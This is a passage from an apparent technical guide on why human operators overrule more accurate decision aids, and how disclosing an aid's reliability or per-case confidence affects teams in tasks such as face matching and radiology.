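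### Duty, control and the wish to contribute

Choosing the detector would not have hurt the 71% of students who said they had nothing to gain from it. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that these students preferred their own decisions for the feeling of control, and cite research by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people often behave illogically to keep an illusion of control.

Wiczorek and Meyer proposed a related motive, the wish to contribute, to explain their students' behaviour. An operator may feel that copying every one of the algorithm's verdicts isn't doing the job, and so may add their own judgement whether or not it improves the result.

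Such motives would explain some behaviour in the face matching studies better than overconfidence does. In Hua and colleagues' study, people whose wrong answer was a guess still kept it about a third of the time when the aid gave the right one. Someone who admits to guessing has little reason to think they know better. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, most participants who did not think they were better than the aid still failed to get its full benefit. But neither study asked people why they kept their answers, and carelessness could have had the same effect.

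Operators may overrule a better algorithm because they feel most needed on the hardest cases. People often make less effort in a group when they feel that the others can manage without them, which psychologists call social loafing. This would lead operators to leave the work to an excellent aid, but the effect depends on the task. In a 1982 experiment by Harkins and Petty, people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone did, but there was no such drop for a detached doorknob, for which uses are harder to find. Operators who feel more needed on harder cases would be least willing to defer to a good aid when they most need it, which might be one reason why the shortfall grows with the difficulty of the task.

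The simplest way to detect these motives is to ask operators in private whether they or the aid would score higher on a set of cases. Overconfident operators will tend to name themselves. An operator who names the aid but often overrules it, even when guessing, probably has another reason. Using an aid that never errs makes the test clearer. In *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2025) gave people making simulated firing decisions advice from such a machine. Someone who knows the aid is infallible can't improve their chances by overruling it, so doing so would be an action error.

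### Answering for the outcome

An officer who lets an impostor through may have to explain why, and having relied on the software may be a poor excuse. The officer may then find it safer to stop a traveller they doubt, whatever the software's result, even if this makes the officer and software less accurate together.

It is unclear whether higher stakes increase disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues mention interviews in which soldiers from the Gulf War said they had turned off their automated systems. Their framework implies that heavy penalties make people work harder and rely less on an aid, which can lead to disuse. But they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the soldier experiments, none of which varied the stakes.

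The contingent-criterion model may help distinguish accountable operators from overconfident ones. The operator in the earlier examples has a d′ of 1.8 and an aid that is right 90% of the time. If a miss were three times as bad for this operator as a false alarm, the best criterion after each of the aid's verdicts would fall by ln(3)/1.8, or 0.61.

| Operator | Criterion after "target" | Criterion after "no target" | "Target" verdicts overruled per 1,000 cases | "No target" verdicts overruled per 1,000 cases |
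|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | −1.22 | +1.22 | 26 | 26 |
| Fears misses | −1.83 | +0.61 | 10 | 60 |
| Overconfident (believed d′ 2.18 times the true value) | −0.56 | +0.56 | 64 | 64 |

When the aid says "no target", the overconfident operator and the one who fears misses behave almost identically. When it says "target", they differ, because the operator who fears misses hardly ever overrules it. A combined count of overruled verdicts would hide this difference. If the organisation, like the operator who fears misses, considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, that operator is doing exactly what it wants.

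In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the liability explanation by having 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. On average, the radiologists lowered their estimate that a disease was present when the AI was confident that it was absent. If they feared liability, they might have raised their estimate when the AI gave a high probability but refused to lower it when the AI gave a low one. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. However, the cases came from old records and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the results may not hold in a hospital where a missed tumour can lead to a lawsuit.

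### Counting the same evidence twice

In the radiology experiment, radiologists also made an error unrelated to motives. They treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-rays they were reading.

Each radiologist judged cases under four conditions, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. They gave a probability for each finding, which the researchers compared with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. One measure of accuracy was the chance that a patient with a finding would get a higher probability than a patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88.

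Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Radiologists spent about 4% longer on each case when they had the AI, so they had not simply left the work to it. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists made better decisions with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, but worse ones when its prediction was uncertain. Giving the AI too little weight can't fully explain this result, because someone who adjusts too little toward a helpful prediction should still decide better than they would without it.

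Operators can also overrule a better algorithm because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, and that a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI's estimate is 30%. Because that is well above 10%, it would multiply the odds by almost four if it were independent evidence, and raise the radiologist's estimate to 72%. But if the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow, it adds little, and a sensible estimate would be somewhere between 30% and 40%. A radiologist who treats it as independent would report the finding, even though both original estimates were below 50%.

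Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source with the formula

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before seeing it

where both weights should be 1 and the evidence from the AI should exclude anything the radiologist already knows. (The d here is a weight, not the sensitivity d′.) In the model that fitted best, radiologists ignored the overlap, gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and gave their own a weight of 0.88. In the example, these weights would raise the estimate from 40% to about 50%. So radiologists can give the AI too little weight overall and still move in the wrong direction because of it.

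In 22.5% of assessments, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would have moved in the wrong direction. In those cases, access to the AI increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25%, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would have moved in the right direction and not too far, and access to the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 points.

#### Were the radiologists overconfident as well?

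Overconfident radiologists would give their own evidence a weight above 1 in this formula, but the weight was 0.88, slightly below 1. However, the formula starts from the probabilities radiologists gave without the AI, which may already have been exaggerated. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after correcting the probabilities to match how often each finding was actually present, and reached the same conclusions.

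Overconfidence may still explain some of the differences between individual radiologists. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same 227 people across 15 kinds of finding and measured the gap between each person's average confidence and their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a smaller gap gained more from the AI, by about 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation. The effect is small, but the average gain was also only 0.5 points.

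Martin's main measure counts underconfidence and overconfidence equally. When he used the signed difference instead, more overconfident radiologists tended to gain less, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The analysis is also correlational, so it can't show that improving a radiologist's calibration would increase their gain.

#### Explaining the overlap may not be enough

In the Danish experiment, Huang and colleagues told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. When those doctors saw both results, they changed their estimates almost as much as doctors who had two independent results.

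Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct these errors. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have also called for a clear separation of roles (Radiological Society of North America, 2025).

A tester can check whether double counting affects a team by comparing accuracy with and without the aid, separately for cases where the aid's confidence is high and cases where it is low. An operator who only gives a good aid too little weight should do better with it, or at least no worse, in both groups. Lower accuracy with the aid on the low-confidence cases suggests double counting, although it could also occur because operators look less carefully when they have an aid.

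### Finding the cause in a particular team

The table lists what to check before choosing a remedy. A team, or even a single operator, may overrule the algorithm for more than one reason.

| Cause | What to measure | Pattern to expect | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Operators' estimates of their own accuracy, against their unaided scores | Estimates are too high, and operators overrule both kinds of verdict too often, mostly when they feel sure | Feedback on their own accuracy |
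| Distrust of the aid | Operators' estimates of the aid's accuracy, against its score | Estimates are too low, and the same advice has more influence under another name | Reliability figures and practice with the aid |
| Expecting perfection | How often operators overrule the aid before and after an obvious error | A sudden rise after the error | Warning operators in advance how often the aid fails, and on what |
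| Duty, control or the wish to contribute | Which operators think would score higher, they or the aid | They name the aid but overrule it anyway, even when guessing | Giving them cases or duties of their own |
| Accountability | How often operators overrule each kind of verdict | They overrule one kind far more than the other | Agreeing how serious each error is and who answers for it |
| Double counting | Accuracy with and without the aid, by how certain the aid is | The aid makes operators less accurate when it is unsure | Giving each case to the aid or the operator alone |

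## Telling operators how reliable the algorithm is

The simplest remedy for disuse is to tell operators how often the aid is right. The best shift in criterion, ln[r/(1 − r)]/d′, depends on the aid's reliability, r. Operators who don't know r have to estimate it from experience, and overconfidence can distort their estimate.

### Estimating reliability from experience

An officer at a checkpoint seldom learns who was right, so the main clue to the aid's reliability is how often it agrees with the officer. If the operator is right on a share q of cases, and the two make their errors independently, then

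share of cases on which they agree = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

The operator in the earlier examples, who is right 82% of the time, agrees with an aid that is right 90% of the time on about 75% of cases. An operator who knows their own accuracy can work out the aid's accuracy from this agreement rate. But one who believes they are right 90% of the time will infer that the aid is right only 82% of the time, and so will wrongly conclude that they are more accurate than the aid.

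The table uses the contingent-criterion model to show how this would affect the team. The figures are theoretical and assume that the operator reasons correctly from a mistaken starting point.

| Accuracy the operator believes they have alone | Reliability they infer for the aid | Team accuracy if they rely on that inference | Team accuracy if told the true 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% (correct) | 90% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
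| 90% | 82% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| 95% | 78% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| 97.5% | 77% | 86.9% | 89.8% |

In theory, telling operators how reliable the algorithm is should help overconfident operators most. It recovers more than half of what each of them loses, although it doesn't change their opinion of themselves.

Real operators tend to err in this direction. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they had expected it to be perfect.

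Feedback on each case makes it easier for operators to estimate an aid's reliability, but they still need many cases. In 100 cases, an aid that is 90% accurate makes ten errors on average, but it can easily make as few as four or as many as 16 by chance. Learning how often the aid misses a target takes far longer when targets are rare. If 1 case in 100 is a target and the aid catches 90% of targets, the operator will see about one miss in 1,000 cases.

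*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates of an aid's reliability depend on their experience with it and on how noticeable its errors are. It considers whether the estimates respond to differences in reliability and whether they match the true figures. Someone who rates a 95% reliable aid at 80% and an 85% reliable aid at 70%, for example, can tell which is better but will still give both too little weight.

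Noticeable errors could damage an aid's reputation more than hidden ones. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people may come to see an aid as inaccurate if it fails on pairs of faces they find easy. But in their last experiment, people gained about as much from an aid that failed on the easiest pairs (reaching 82.9% accuracy) as from one that failed on the hardest (83.1%). All these participants knew that their aid was 90.5% accurate, which may have protected its reputation.

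### Three ways to state reliability

An organisation can describe the same aid with three kinds of figure:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- The hit and false-alarm rates are the shares of targets and of non-targets that the aid flags. Some organisations give the correct-rejection rate instead, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.
- The predictive value is the chance that a particular verdict is right. "Target" and "no target" each have their own.

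The hit rate and the predictive value are easy to confuse. The hit rate is the share of cases containing a target that the aid flags. An operator who sees a flag needs the predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged case contains a target.

Suppose an aid flags 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, and 1 case in 100 is a target. Among 10,000 cases, 100 are targets, and the aid flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 non-targets. So only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

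The result depends heavily on how common targets are.

| Share of cases that are targets | Overall accuracy | Chance that "target" is right | Chance that "no target" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.9% | 99.99% |

The aid's hit rate, false-alarm rate and overall accuracy are the same in every row. An operator given only these three figures couldn't tell whether nine alarms in ten were right or fewer than one in 100. A better aid reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport alarm that is right on 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16% of its alarms are right.

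Operators could in principle calculate the predictive values from the hit and false-alarm rates, using Bayes' rule as in the example. According to Du and colleagues, people find this hard because they may not know how common targets are, may neglect that figure even if they know it, or may mistake the hit rate for the predictive value.

### Which figure served operators best

Du and colleagues compared the three forms in an experiment with 60 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and also had to report any person who appeared in four photographs from drones. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it found someone and otherwise stayed silent. The photographs were on a separate display, so a student who wanted to check them had to leave the joystick task.

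The students completed 50 ten-second trials with a weaker detector (d′ of 1.5) and 50 with a better one (d′ of 3). A person appeared on 30% of trials, but the researchers didn't tell the students this. One group learned each detector's overall accuracy, which was 74% for the weaker and 90% for the better. Another learned the predictive values, or how often an alarm and silence were each right, which were 54% and 92% for the weaker detector and 78% and 97% for the better one. The third group learned the hit and correct-rejection rates, which were 87% and 69% for the weaker detector and 93% and 89% for the better one.

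The table gives the share of silences that students accepted without checking the photographs, and their average score per trial out of 15 for the two tasks together.

| Figure given | Silences accepted, weaker detector | Silences accepted, better detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
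| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

Students who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than either of the other groups. They often checked the photographs when the detector was silent, even though it was nearly always right in those cases, and did worse on the joystick task as a result.

The form of the figure made no significant difference to detection, to how much students trusted the detector, or to how often they accepted an alarm without checking. All three groups were right on 84% to 86% of trials with the weaker detector and 90% to 91% with the better one. Predictive values therefore helped students decide when to look, which matters most to operators with other work to do. The experiment gives no evidence that these values would help an officer who examines every case.

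Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of acceptance: if 97% of silences are right, operators should accept 97% of them. But students could not tell from a silence whether it was one of the 3% that were wrong. If checking was not worthwhile on average, the best policy was never to check.

Du and colleagues also review earlier experiments, and those that disclosed predictive values had mostly good results. In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had people use an identification aid to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. Its "friendly" verdict was always right, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The researchers told half the participants how reliable an "unknown" verdict was, which improved their trust and reliance. A single overall figure would have suited neither verdict, because the operator could accept every "friendly" but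 had to look carefully after an "unknown".

In 2011 Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tried different ways of displaying this information in the same task. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with its verdict than when it showed the two separately, and when reliability appeared as a random mesh pattern instead of a pie chart. But in a 2017 experiment cited by Du and colleagues, showing people how likely a sonar signal was to be a target did not improve their ability to tell targets from noise.

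### Experiments that disclosed an aid's accuracy

Carragher and Hancock's Experiments 2a and 2b come closest to testing disclosure in face matching. Both repeated the design of Experiment 1a, but with an aid that was right on either 92.9% or 54.8% of pairs. The researchers told participants the aid's exact accuracy in Experiment 2a, but in 2b said only that it would be right on "most" trials, which was true of both aids.

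| Aid | Participants knew its accuracy | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | Yes | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | No | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Yes | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | No | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Carragher and Hancock predicted that people would gain more from the better aid if they knew how accurate it was. The gain was 7.4 percentage points with disclosure and 7.0 without, and knowing the accuracy had no significant effect overall. The published margins of error are wide enough that disclosure could have raised the gain by nearly 4 points or lowered it by about 3. The comparison is also between two experiments with different participants, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment that randomly assigned people to be told the accuracy or not.

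Even a benefit of 4 points would have left most of the gap between participants and the aid. Participants who knew that the aid was 92.9% accurate still scored 9 points below it. On average they made about 13 errors in 84 pairs, and the aid made six, so at least seven of their errors came from overruling the aid when it was correct.

The weaker aid did no significant harm, even to people who didn't know how poor it was. This is surprising because Zhang and colleagues cite a review suggesting that aids less than about 70% to 75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid. Carragher and Hancock conclude that participants could partly gauge the aid's accuracy for themselves. They might have done so without feedback by noticing how often the aid agreed with them. Under the formula for agreement, someone who is right on 76% of pairs would agree with the better aid about 72% of the time, but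 with the weaker one only about 53% of the time. A gap that large is easy to notice, so telling participants the aid's accuracy would have added less. It would be much harder to tell an 85% aid from a 90% one this way.

More recently, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, changed only what people believed about the aid. Their 94 participants matched 192 pairs of faces in four blocks, one of them without an aid. In the other three, the aid was the same face recognition program, which was right about 93% of the time, but the researchers presented it as three programs, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate, and one of unknown accuracy.

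Among the aided blocks, average accuracy was highest when participants weren't told how accurate the program was and lowest when they thought it was 70% accurate, but none of the differences between the three labels was statistically significant. Participants performed significantly better with the 95% and unknown labels than with no aid, while the improvement with the 70% label fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

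This experiment suggests that a stated figure influences people less than it mathematically should, even when the figure is badly wrong. It doesn't show that withholding a figure is better. The participants were good at the task, and 30 of the 94 were more accurate than the program even in the block they did alone, so many had little to gain from following it more. Each participant also saw all three labels and may have noticed that the three "programs" performed much alike.

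#### Disclosing a bias towards false alarms

An aid's designers can also choose how readily it raises an alarm (its criterion), so operators may need to know this setting as well as the aid's accuracy. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. A detection system put a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine, and was right on 83% of images throughout (d′ of 2). In one block of 100 images, it gave false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. In another block, the rates were 24% and 10%. The researchers told only half the participants which setting was in use.

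Informed participants trusted the system more. They also answered "mine" about equally readily under both settings, whereas uninformed participants answered "mine" more readily when the system gave more false alarms. The informed participants' consistency was better because mines were equally common in both blocks. It is also consistent with the contingent-criterion model, in which the operator should be more sceptical of a system that raises more alarms, roughly cancelling out the extra alarms.

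Disclosure changed participants' trust and how much they leaned towards one answer, but it did not significantly improve their ability to distinguish mines from other objects. Across both groups, accuracy was 81% and 82% with the system, compared with 84% in a later block without it. Two sources that were each right about 83% of the time could have reached about 90% together, according to Meyer and Kuchar's shortcut formula.

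The script's wording may have made the information harder to use. Participants were told that the system would give a false alarm on 24% (or 12%) "of the trials". Those percentages applied only to mine-free images, so false alarms occurred on half that share of all trials. As published, the script also paired the higher false-alarm rate with finding fewer mines, although that setting found more.

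### Warning operators that the aid makes mistakes

Some organisations might prefer to give operators a warning instead of a number. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings with people who had no medical background. After training, participants searched mammograms for a mass. Red boxes marked suspicious areas on some of the images. Boxes in the wrong place led people to miss masses and to report masses that weren't there.

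In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes had been found to help greatly, and 20 read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer "if incorrectly used". The two groups performed similarly.

The second experiment, with 40 new participants, used much stronger wording. One group was told that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and to use them. The other was told that the boxes were often wrong and to ignore them. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. When a box was in the right place, the two groups missed about the same number of cancers. In a third experiment, where only 10% of images contained a cancer, the strong warning again reduced false alarms but not misses.

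Each experiment compared a warning with praise and had no group that received neither, so the results don't show how well a warning works on its own. Part of the difference may have come from praise making people rely on the boxes too much. In the second experiment, the effects on misses and false alarms were only just significant.

Ignoring the boxes was not the best policy either. Of every 105 boxes in that experiment, 60 marked a cancer, 20 were in the wrong place on an image with a cancer and 25 were on an image without one. An image with a box had a 76% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 21% for an image without a box. Anyone who followed the instruction completely would not have used this information. Participants seem not to have followed it completely, since correct boxes still helped them, much as Fysh and Bindemann's labels influenced people who had been told to ignore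 them.

A strong warning may be appropriate when an aid's cues are wrong nearly half the time, as these were, and its users follow them too closely. The same warning could lead operators who already overrule a 95% accurate aid too often to overrule it even more.

### Why a correct figure is not enough

Telling operators how accurate the algorithm is doesn't correct their estimates of their own accuracy. An operator who thinks they are right 97.5% of the time may even see the algorithm's 90% accuracy as a reason to overrule it. Correcting the operator's estimate requires measuring how accurate they are.

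Operators may also not believe the accuracy figure they are told. Carragher and colleagues' participants, for example, estimated that their 95% accurate aid was 88% accurate. But disbelief can't fully explain why operators overrule an aid. Carragher and Hancock's participants overruled many correct verdicts from an aid they knew to be 97.6% accurate, and even an operator who reduced that figure to 90% should have accepted nearly all its verdicts.

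Operators also can't tell from a percentage what to do. If they have been told to correct the system when they think it is wrong, as Carragher and Hancock's participants were, they may concentrate on looking for errors and forget how few there are.

A designer could turn the reliability figure into an expected number of disagreements. In the first worked example, the operator who makes the best use of a 90% aid overrules about 52 verdicts in 1,000. A team whose operators overrule 150 in 1,000 would know that something was wrong without knowing the right answers. Telling operators this number might work better than telling them "90%", but an organisation should test this first, because operators might treat the number as a quota.

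### When a true figure misleads

A high figure can cause misuse if operators misread what it measures. Suppose the aid that flags 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets is used at a checkpoint where 1 case in 100 is a target. An operator with a d′ of 1.8 who thinks that nine alarms in ten are right will use the criterion of −1.22 from the earlier example. Over 10,000 cases, they will uphold about 620 of the aid's 990 false alarms and catch 88 of the 90 flagged targets. With a neutral criterion, they would uphold about 180 false alarms and catch 73 targets. Whether the 15 extra targets justify 440 more wrongful stops depends on how serious each error is, but an operator who has misread the figure won't know they are making this choice.

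A high figure might also make people less alert to the algorithm's errors. In Kokje and colleagues' statistical model, a wrong verdict harmed accuracy more under the 95% label than under the other two. The evidence is thin, because only 14 pairs carried wrong verdicts and direct comparisons between the labels were not significant. Kokje and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Fysh and Bindemann gave people a round of entirely correct verdicts, with feedback. Afterwards, participants followed the aid more and made more errors when it was wrong. An organisation that introduces an aid by demonstrating it on easy cases could produce the same effect without stating any figure.

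#### Different cases

Reliability figures describe the cases on which someone tested the aid. The face recognition program that Kokje and colleagues used was right on 92.9% of the pairs it classified, but 11 of its 14 errors were on pairs from a database of Arab faces and the other three were on pairs from a database of white faces. Each database supplied about 100 pairs, so the program was about 89% accurate on the Arab faces and 97% accurate on the white faces. With so few errors, the true gap could be smaller or larger, but an operator who had only the overall figure would have had no reason to treat the program's results for the two groups differently.

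#### Different prevalence

Predictive values are the easiest figures to use, but they change whenever targets become more or less common. If impostors rose from 1 traveller in 100 to 1 in 10, the chance that an alarm was right would rise from 8% to 50% without any change in the aid. Hit and false-alarm rates are steadier, as long as the cases stay similar. An organisation should therefore record those rates and use them to recalculate the predictive values for each site.

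#### An aid that gets worse

An aid's reliability can also fall without anyone announcing it. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses how people detect this, using data from 60 participants. Their aids started at 75% or 90% reliability, then either stayed there or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points.

Operators probably won't notice small losses in accuracy quickly. Over 100 cases, an aid that has fallen from 90% to 85% accuracy makes about 15 errors, but an aid still at 90% would make at least 15 about 7% of the time. This comparison assumes that the operator sees every error, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. Regular tests with known answers would detect the change more dependably and keep operators from trusting the aid too much because of an outdated accuracy figure.

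### What to tell operators

A good disclosure gives a separate figure for each verdict, calculated for the place where the operator works. It should use counts instead of percentages where possible, since Du and colleagues cite research in which people reasoned more accurately with them. For the aid in the prevalence example, a notice might read:

> Out of every 1,000 cases at this checkpoint, about 10 are targets. The software flags about 108 cases, of which 9 are targets and 99 are not. It passes about 892 cases, of which 1 is a target.

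The notice should also give the date the organisation last tested the aid and the kinds of cases it was tested on. If the aid is much less reliable for some cases, such as old photographs or a particular group of faces, the notice should give separate figures for them. Operators also need to know how the organisation weighs a miss against a false alarm, because the counts alone don't determine how much evidence to require after an alarm when 8% of alarms are correct.

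Words such as "highly accurate" are a poor substitute for exact figures. Du and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which people were told that a monitoring system's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". There was no evidence that they performed better than people in an earlier study who were given no such information.

Finally, the organisation should check that operators have understood. Du and colleagues had each student work out the relevant figure from a fresh example, and repeated the explanation until the student got it right. A quicker check is to ask operators how many of the next 100 alarms they expect to be real. Anyone at this checkpoint who answers 90 has confused the hit rate with the chance that an alarm is real.

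## Showing the algorithm's confidence in each case

An aid's overall reliability figure is the same for every verdict, although the aid is usually more accurate on some cases than on others. Many aids also compute a score for the strength of the evidence in each case. Designers can display this score as a percentage or as one of a few messages, such as "danger", "warning", "possibly safe" and "safe" (a graded or likelihood alarm). The operator can then accept the verdicts that have strong evidence and look harder at the other cases.

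The formula for the best criterion shift stays the same, except that r is now the chance that this particular verdict is right. The table applies it to the operator in the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 1.8 and sees equal numbers of targets and non-targets.

| Aid's confidence | Best shift | Correct verdicts overruled, per 1,000 cases | Wrong verdicts overruled, per 1,000 cases | Team accuracy |
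|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.55 | Fewer than 1 of 990 | Fewer than 1 of 10 | 99.0% |
| 60% | 0.23 | 78 of 600 | 300 of 400 | 82.2% |

The operator should almost never overrule the aid when its confidence is 99%, but at 60% they should rely mainly on their own eyes and overrule it in more than a third of cases.

Suppose half the cases are of each kind, so the aid is right 79.5% of the time overall. An operator who knows only that figure should shift by 0.75 on every case, which gives a team accuracy of 87.0%. Seeing the aid's confidence in each case would raise this to 90.6%. An operator who thought their d′ was 2.18 times its true value would improve from 85.6% to 89.8%. In theory, confidence scores help overconfident operators at least as much as others.

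These figures assume that the operator sees equally well in both kinds of case. If a blurred photograph lowers the aid's confidence and also leaves the operator guessing, looking harder won't help, and the operator should follow even a verdict given with 60% confidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly argues that the benefit of assistance depends on both the AI's accuracy and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. In its simulations, a rule for calibrating trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

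### The scores have to be calibrated

An aid's confidence, like an operator's, is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right. The scores also need resolution, meaning they should differ between cases the aid is likely to get right and cases it is likely to get wrong. An aid that was right on 80% of cases and displayed 80% on every one would be calibrated, but its scores would not help the operator decide which cases to examine more closely.

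Some scores are not probabilities. A face recognition program's similarity score of 0.8, for example, doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the faces match. To convert scores into probabilities, an organisation has to group test cases by score and count how often the aid was right in each group. Like predictive values, these probabilities have to be recalculated for each site, because they depend on how common targets are. Checking high scores takes a lot of cases. An aid that displays 99% should make about three errors in 300 such cases, but an aid that is right only 98% of the time would still make three or fewer in about 15% of samples that size.

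Miscalibrated confidence scores can make a team less accurate than the operator alone. If the aid displays 99% on cases where it is right only 80% of the time, an operator who believes it will be right on 81.0% of those cases, compared with 81.6% without help and 87.2% with an accurate score. Displaying 60% on the same cases does less harm, because the operator would still be right on 84.6% of them.

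Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of an AI showing too little or too much confidence. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In a second experiment with 126 people, the researchers also told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs.

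| Average confidence displayed | Gain in accuracy, participants not told | Gain in accuracy, participants told |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overstated) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, participants lost about two-fifths of the improvement. Only 26% to 29% of those who weren't told their AI was miscalibrated recognised what was wrong with it, and most thought its confidence was appropriate. They followed the AI too little when its confidence was understated and too much when it was overstated.

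Telling participants that the AI's confidence scores were miscalibrated helped about three-quarters of them to recognise the problem, but didn't significantly improve their results. Participants who knew that the AI was overconfident accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. They had begun to doubt its answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were no less accurate. An organisation that discovers its aid's scores are miscalibrated should therefore correct the scores instead of relying on a warning.

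### What happened when researchers displayed confidence

Some experiments already described found no clear benefit from showing the algorithm's confidence. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better with graded evidence about the dots, even when the aid expressed it as a percentage or as odds such as 39 to 1. Similarity scores also made no significant difference in Carragher and Hancock's face matching experiments.

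The effect of showing an algorithm's confidence may depend partly on the algorithm's quality. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people sort 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Participants answered alone, saw an image classifier's advice, answered again and then learned the right answer. The study used three classifiers, one much less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Half the participants saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for answers in which the classifier had more confidence.

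Displaying the algorithm's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the best classifier and about 75% with the worst.

With the best classifier, people who saw its confidence changed their answers less often but ended up more accurate, perhaps because they could keep their own answer when they were confident and the classifier was not. With the worst classifier, they changed their answers more often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its confidence scores misled people, because they were the most poorly calibrated of the three. But this classifier was also the least accurate, so the experiment can't confirm that poor calibration was the cause. The shaded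 display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which might have mattered more than its confidence. The analysis adjusted for how distorted each photograph was but not for participants' ability. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, chance differences in ability could account for effects of roughly this size.

In a visual search task, exact calibration mattered less than it did for Li and colleagues. Jones, Trumbo and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, compared appropriate, inflated, deflated and random confidence values with no values. Random values probably harmed performance, while the other kinds probably helped people stay accurate over time. But appropriate values were no more useful than inflated or deflated ones. People may have used the scores mainly to rank cases, which is still possible when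 scores are always too high but not when they are random.

Directing people to the cases where an algorithm is unsure does not guarantee that they will judge those cases independently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and answered only 46 correctly. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where its first choice was right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points where its first choice was wrong. Even on these low-confidence questions, people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

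#### Explaining the advice helped more than grading it

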